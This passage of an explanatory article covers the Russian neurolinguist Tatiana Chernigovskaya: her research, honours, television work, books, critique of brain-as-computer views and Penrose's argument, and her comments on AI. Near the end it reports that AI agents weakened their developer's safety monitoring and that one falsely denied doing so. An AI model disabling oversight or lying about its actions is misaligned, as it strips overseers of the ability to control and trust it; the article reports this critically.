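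They found the effect in both speaking and comprehension. In comprehension, nouns of all three genders could distract people, but only when the main noun was of certain genders. This suggests that the main noun matters more, contrary to the usual explanation. In speaking, feminine nouns had the strongest effect and neuter nouns the weakest, whereas in comprehension masculine nouns had the weakest. An earlier Russian experiment had produced only seven gender errors in 1,155 answers, and its researchers had concluded that the effect did not exist in the language.

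Chernigovskaya has also studied simultaneous interpreters, who listen in one language while speaking in another. In St Petersburg University's *When a person relies on AI to solve complex cognitive problems* (2025), she said she wanted to know how the brain copes at such speed, but didn't describe any findings. When asked about recent discoveries, she said nothing she had done in science counted as one.

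### A view from Moscow

Most descriptions of Chernigovskaya's standing come from her own university, which calls her a leading specialist in Russia and abroad. Ivanova, Malyutina and Dragoy (2021), writing from outside the university, name her in *Advancing Neurolinguistics in Russia* among the contributors to Russia's rich tradition of research on language, along with the psycholinguists Revekka Frumkina and Alexey Leontiev. But they describe psycholinguistics and neurolinguistics in the early 2000s as "fragmented and often only qualitative", meaning that researchers tended to describe individual patients or examples instead of measuring and testing. In their view, the lack of a strong experimental school allowed methods without good evidence to spread in schools and clinics.

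The three are not neutral, because they helped to build the Center for Language and Brain at HSE University in Moscow, and their paper presents the centre as the answer to this weakness. A poor picture of the field before they started makes the centre's achievements look greater. However, they cite another researcher's critical review of the field in support, and they openly acknowledge their own failures, including several brain-imaging projects on stroke patients that they abandoned because they lacked the expertise.

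Chernigovskaya's work is a fairly good answer to the complaint about qualitative research. The 2003 verb study was a quantitative experiment, and in 2006 she published a brain-imaging study of how intonation helps people understand sentence structure. Both appeared before the Moscow group began its first experiments in 2009–2010. The imaging study matters most because Ivanova and colleagues call the brain mechanisms of language the least studied area of Russian experimental linguistics. Access to the Bechtereva Institute of the Human Brain, also in St Petersburg, may have helped her. She listed it as an affiliation alongside the university in a 2021 article.

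Her work does much less to reduce fragmentation. Research groups can compare their results only if they use the same materials and tests, and the Moscow group has done more to provide them. It published a database of Russian nouns and verbs, with ratings of how early people learn each word and how easily they can picture its meaning. It also designed the Russian Aphasia Test, which measures a patient's understanding, repetition and speech, and spent 2014 to 2019 trying it out on hundreds of people. Hospitals across Russia can use such a test to compare their patients with others. Chernigovskaya's group used tests of Russian verbs in its own aphasia experiment, but the university doesn't credit her with any standard test for clinics.

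She has connected researchers more through organisations than through shared tools. From 2008 to 2010 she was president of the Interregional Association for Cognitive Studies, the Russian society for the field. The university credits her with organising more than 50 conferences, symposia and round tables.

### Honours and official posts

The Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters made Chernigovskaya a member in 2006. This is the best evidence among her main honours of her reputation with scholars abroad, because the academy chooses its own members and has no connection with her employer or the Russian state. The Semiotic Society of Finland has also made her an honorary member.

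The Russian president named Chernigovskaya an Honoured Scientist on 9 January 2010, in a decree that honoured staff of St Petersburg University. This state honour recognises her career rather than a particular finding.

The Russian Academy of Education is a state academy for education and related sciences, separate from the larger and better-known Russian Academy of Sciences. Chernigovskaya was a corresponding member of the Academy of Education, the lower of its two ranks, in 2019 and still in December 2021, and had become a full member by September 2024. According to St Petersburg University's Chinese-language site, the academy gave her its Lev Vygotsky medal for her contribution to science education while she was a corresponding member.

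In 2021 she won the national "Professor of the Year" award in biological sciences, the field of her own doctorate, although most of her doctoral students were linguists. That year she also received the Star of Academician Dmitry Likhachev, a St Petersburg award for science and culture whose earlier winners include the physicist Zhores Alferov and the children's writer Astrid Lindgren.

Chernigovskaya has also held three official posts that gave her a voice in science policy:

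- The presidential Council for Science and Education advises the Russian president. She was a member by 2019 and also sat on its working group for priority and interdisciplinary research.
- The Higher Attestation Commission oversees the award of research degrees in Russia. She joined on 22 May 2019, two years before cognitive science became an official specialty, but there is no evidence that she brought about the change.
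- The Academy of Sciences' council on the methodology of artificial intelligence and cognitive research brings together philosophers, mathematicians and neuroscientists. The academy appointed her to the council's bureau on 25 June 2019.

She still directs the institute and is a full member of the Academy of Education, as St Petersburg University told the Russian technology news site CNews on 30 October 2026. It is less clear whether she still holds her other posts. The Russian biography, written in 2021 or later, lists all three official posts but calls her only the acting head of the convergence department. The university's announcements about her since 2024 mention neither the department nor the three posts.

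## How did she become a popular lecturer, and what does she tell the public?

Television made Chernigovskaya known outside the universities. She presented two series on Kultura, Russia's state arts channel, *The Starry Sky of Thinking* and *Let's Show a Mirror to Nature*, and had a slot called "Intellect" in the programme *Night* on Petersburg's Fifth Channel. The Kultura titles echo Kant, who wrote of the starry sky above him and the moral law within him, and Hamlet, who wanted actors to hold a mirror up to nature. She often returns to Kant's line. She used it in her 2013 book to warn that knowledge brings responsibility, and again in her 2024 interview with RIA Novosti.

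She was already an established populariser of science by 2008, when the Russian Academy of Sciences gave her a diploma for this work. She received the "For Loyalty to Science" award in 2016 and the academy's gold medal for 2017. In March 2025 St Petersburg University announced that she had won the OGANESSON Prize for popularising science and for research that combines neurobiology, linguistics and psychology.

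The size of her audience is harder to establish. Sergienko and Alexandrov wrote in 2015 that her appearances always brought programmes high ratings, but they gave no figures. In July 2026 RIA Novosti listed books by David Eagleman, an American neuroscientist, and by Chernigovskaya and Anokhin as Russia's most popular on the brain. This ranking compares her only with others who write on that subject and doesn't show how many people read her.

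She also writes essays for magazines. In "It's not me, it's my brain" (2013), she objected to a fashion for blaming the brain for bad behaviour, or even for the whole course of a life. She wrote that the fashion had not yet crossed the ocean to Russia but would.

Her lectures move quickly between anecdotes and very large questions. On 24 August 2026 she gave a talk titled "Cognition: who or what?" at a cognitive science conference in Nizhny Novgorod. According to the local news agency NIA Nizhny Novgorod, she began by asking how many people have ever lived. She called the question badly put, because the answer depends on whom we count as human, and then gave a very rough figure of 120 billion for modern *Homo sapiens*. Later she recalled asking the Dalai Lama whether a mosquito has consciousness. He said that of course it does, and when one landed on his hand he slid a sheet of paper under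 it and let it out. The story isn't evidence that mosquitoes are conscious, but it probably helps listeners remember the question. She went on to discuss ants, octopuses and crows, whose abilities she takes as evidence that cognition is not unique to humans.

### Two books and their reviewers

*The Cheshire Smile of Schrödinger's Cat* (2013) collects her work on language, evolution and consciousness. In the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat sits in a closed box with poison that a decaying atom may release. Taken literally, quantum theory leaves the cat both alive and dead until someone looks. Sergienko and Alexandrov read the title as a metaphor for how uncertain the human sciences still are. It makes sense only as a metaphor because the thought experiment is not about minds.

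The book starts from the hypothesis that language is an interface between the brain, consciousness and the world. Chernigovskaya argues that her data on aphasia and on children with language disorders fit neither of the two main models of language, which describe it as separate modules or as one learning network. She asks researchers to tolerate rival theories until someone finds a third. She also rejects the search for a "language gene" or for one place in the brain that contains language.

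The two psychologists admired almost all of this. One of their few reservations was that she was too optimistic in saying the fashion for dividing everything between the left and right brain had passed long ago. They said teachers, journalists and many psychologists still use the idea. Both work in Moscow, not at her university, but Alexandrov is not a detached reviewer, because she cites his research in her articles.

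*The Brain and Its "I"* (2026), written with Anokhin, is harder to read. In *Troitsky Variant – Nauka*, Svetlana Yastrebova described its three parts. The first she described is a short illustrated history of brain research that avoids the usual textbook stories and includes, for instance, Karl Marx's enthusiasm for phrenology, the reading of character from bumps on the skull, and Napoleon's contempt for it. The dialogues between Chernigovskaya and Anokhin, recorded in the Altai mountains several years earlier, are much longer. The rest is talks and articles.

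The dialogues list 20 questions that a theory of the brain must answer, and they end by equating the brain with the mind. Much of the theory is Anokhin's. He describes the brain as a "cognitome", a hypernetwork of neurons, or roughly a network built out of other networks. Chernigovskaya asks whether researchers should be looking for processes, as in physics, or things, as biologists often do. Yastrebova pointed out that nobody has defined "mind" and that the dialogues themselves treat their Russian translation of the word as a convention. Without a clearer definition, it is difficult to test the claim that the brain is the mind.

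### A brain that makes meanings

Chernigovskaya's main message to the public is that the brain's chief work is to produce meanings, and that researchers who only measure neurons will never find them. This is also the thesis of her article *More on Brain and Semiosis* (2021). In a note in a physiology journal a year earlier, she complained that scientists had for decades treated the brain as an automaton that takes in information, processes it and reacts.

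Her best argument is that meaning depends on more than one person. In Nizhny Novgorod she told her audience that glasses are called glasses only because people agreed on the word, and that they could have chosen "apple" instead. In the article she adds that a text's meaning arises between the person who makes it and the person who receives it, usually only if they have comparable cultural backgrounds. A complete map of one reader's neurons would therefore leave out part of what the text means.

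She also treats art as evidence of what a brain can do with attention and perception, and thinks artists often discovered this before scientists studied it. Baroque painters light the part of a picture that matters, surrealists try out combinations that do not exist, and composers play with time. At a conference of the Russian Association for the Promotion of Science, covered in St Petersburg University's *We don't have the faintest idea how reflexivity occurs in the brain*, she recommended reading creators' letters, diaries and drafts to see how they thought. Such documents could suggest good hypotheses, but they record only what their authors wrote down, and experiments would still have to test the hypotheses. Her own group's eye tracking is more convincing because it can show how readers with different purposes work through the same text.

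At the same conference she drew a stronger conclusion: "Our brain is not a computer." The brain isn't built like a laptop, but neuroscientists who call it a computer usually mean that it transforms information in ways that rules could describe, and it could create meanings by doing that. In the 2021 article she says that most of what small children learn about language is the meanings of words, citing a study by Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi. They estimated this learning in bits, the unit used to measure computer storage. Their study supports her view that meaning matters more than grammar, but it doesn't show that a computer could not handle meaning.

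In her 2013 book she had given other reasons for dropping the comparison, including the importance of context, the vagueness of human descriptions, and humour. Programs of the time handled all of these badly. Today's language models routinely work with context and vague requests, which suggests that at least some of her reasons reflected the limits of 2013 software rather than permanent ones.

### The quadrillion

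In the same conference talk, which the university's report does not date but which she gave after Roger Penrose won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2020, Chernigovskaya tried to put a number on the brain's complexity. She multiplied 85 billion neurons by the five states that she said each can take and by about 10,000 connections per neuron, and arrived at a quadrillion. The multiplication is roughly right:

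85,000,000,000 × 5 × 10,000 = 4,250,000,000,000,000, or 4.25 quadrillion.

The meaning of this number is less clear. Multiplying 85 billion neurons by 10,000 connections each gives 850 trillion connections, a fifth of her figure. (If the 10,000 includes both incoming and outgoing connections, the total is half that, because each connection is counted twice.) Multiplying 850 trillion by five gives the number of ways to pick one connection and one state of the neuron it belongs to, which is not a useful quantity.

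Her quadrillion is also far too small to be the number of states the whole brain can be in. Three neurons with five states each have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible combinations, not 15. For 85 billion neurons, the total is five multiplied by itself 85 billion times, which has about 59 billion digits, while her quadrillion has 16. Many of these combinations would never occur, since neurons influence one another, but the real total would still be vastly larger than hers. Her general point about complexity still holds, and the correct calculation would have supported it more strongly.

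### Penrose and understanding

Chernigovskaya supports her view of the brain with Penrose's claim that understanding is not algorithmic, meaning that no set of step-by-step instructions could reproduce it. She covers the claim in a single sentence in *Biology, environment, and culture* (Chernigovskaya, 2020). At the conference, she concluded from it that modelling the brain's complex functions is impossible in principle, however good the equipment becomes.

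The argument starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem applies to any fixed set of axioms and mechanical rules of proof that covers ordinary arithmetic and never leads to a contradiction. For any such set, Gödel showed how to build a statement about numbers, usually called G, which in effect means "these rules cannot prove G". The rules cannot prove it, so G is true. Penrose supposes that a mathematician's understanding follows some algorithm. That algorithm would have its own G, which it could not prove. Yet the mathematician, having followed Gödel's reasoning, can see that G is true. Penrose concludes that the mathematician must be doing something that the algorithm cannot.

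The standard reply to Penrose, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made against an earlier version of the argument, is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the rules are free of contradiction, and a machine that follows the rules can prove that too. To know that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that the rules are free of contradiction. This would be hard to know about an algorithm complicated enough to describe a human mind, and mathematicians do sometimes contradict themselves.

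Penrose then looks for the missing ingredient in quantum physics, but there is little reason to follow him if the first step fails. Chernigovskaya's 2020 summary also describes the non-computable ability as "some kind of an analog computer". An ordinary analogue computer would not provide such an ability, because a digital computer can imitate it to any desired accuracy.

### What she says about artificial intelligence

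She approves of some uses of AI and is alarmed by others. In the March 2025 interview with St Petersburg University, she welcomed it for routine tasks and large datasets, such as thousands of X-rays that no doctor could get through. But she had read articles, which she didn't name, suggesting that people who hand demanding mental work to AI may lose creative ability. She said that if she lost the ability to think in this way, it would be her own fault. For dissertations that a chatbot might have written, she recommended an oral examination with searching questions.

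*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) partly supports her. Nearly a thousand Turkish school students practised mathematics, some of them with a chatbot. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam that allowed no AI. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely removed the harm, so the way people use AI also matters.

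The other study complicates her distinction between routine work and thinking, because it suggests that doctors can lose skill when AI helps them read medical images, a kind of help she had said we should welcome. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. When they worked without it, they found growths in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Neither study measured creativity, which was her main concern.

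Her position on what AI can do has shifted. In the 2021 article she was struck by AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. It beat its rival Stockfish at chess while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. She wrote that the gap between intuition and logic had closed, and called this something like an attack on our ideas of human intelligence.

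She described a different gap in St Petersburg University's *The gap between AI and natural intelligence remains unbridged*, a RIA Novosti report on a talk at the Academy of Sciences. The report is undated, but its number in the university's archive suggests late 2024 or early 2025. She told the conference that humans think with meanings, while AI handles only syntax, the arrangement of symbols, and has no body, common sense, worldview or society of its own. But she said the gap had not closed "yet", and called that the key word. That word is hard to reconcile with her use of Penrose, according to whom no amount of progress would help.

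Some of the list soon became dated. She asked what people would do if AI began to make discoveries like Newton's. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents working together had found it in 88 hours ("Why would you ruin your career?", *Live Science*, 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes who deserves credit for the method. People set the agents to work, so they were not a society in her sense, but it would be odd to describe them as software that only shuffled symbols without any grasp of the problem. The proof doesn't refute Penrose, who never denied that machines could find proofs within fixed rules.

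A few weeks before that announcement, in Nizhny Novgorod, she had described AI's limits differently. She said that AI has no real picture of the world but is so well trained that it behaves as if it had one, and that it struggles to transfer knowledge between fields and relate it to the physical world. According to NIA Nizhny Novgorod, she cited the philosopher David Chalmers in separating thinking from understanding, and explained understanding as compression, the ability to say what a text is ultimately about. This is a surprising test, since language models summarise texts well.

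Her worry about control has held up better. In September 2024 she told RIA Novosti that neither a pause nor a ban would work, because some competitor would always carry on. By March 2025 she was saying, "We will not be able to shut AI down," and she called colleagues who disagreed ignorant. She didn't explain what would prevent a shutdown. In October 2026, however, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring," 2026). One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. The cases show that monitoring can fail, but they are far from proving that nobody could turn the system off.

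Her most serious warning is about conscious machines. At the Academy of Sciences she said that she had no objection to AI as a tool, but that if people created "progeny" that came to have experiences of its own, they would face a moral crisis of unimaginable size. Anokhin, who spoke at the same conference, thought that artificial consciousness might be possible but that nobody should try to build it. Engineers would need to know what to avoid to follow that advice, and Chernigovskaya has acknowledged that this knowledge is far off. In 2024 she defined consciousness for RIA Novosti as the ability to reason, to judge oneself and to work out what others are thinking, but added that she might give a different answer in two days.
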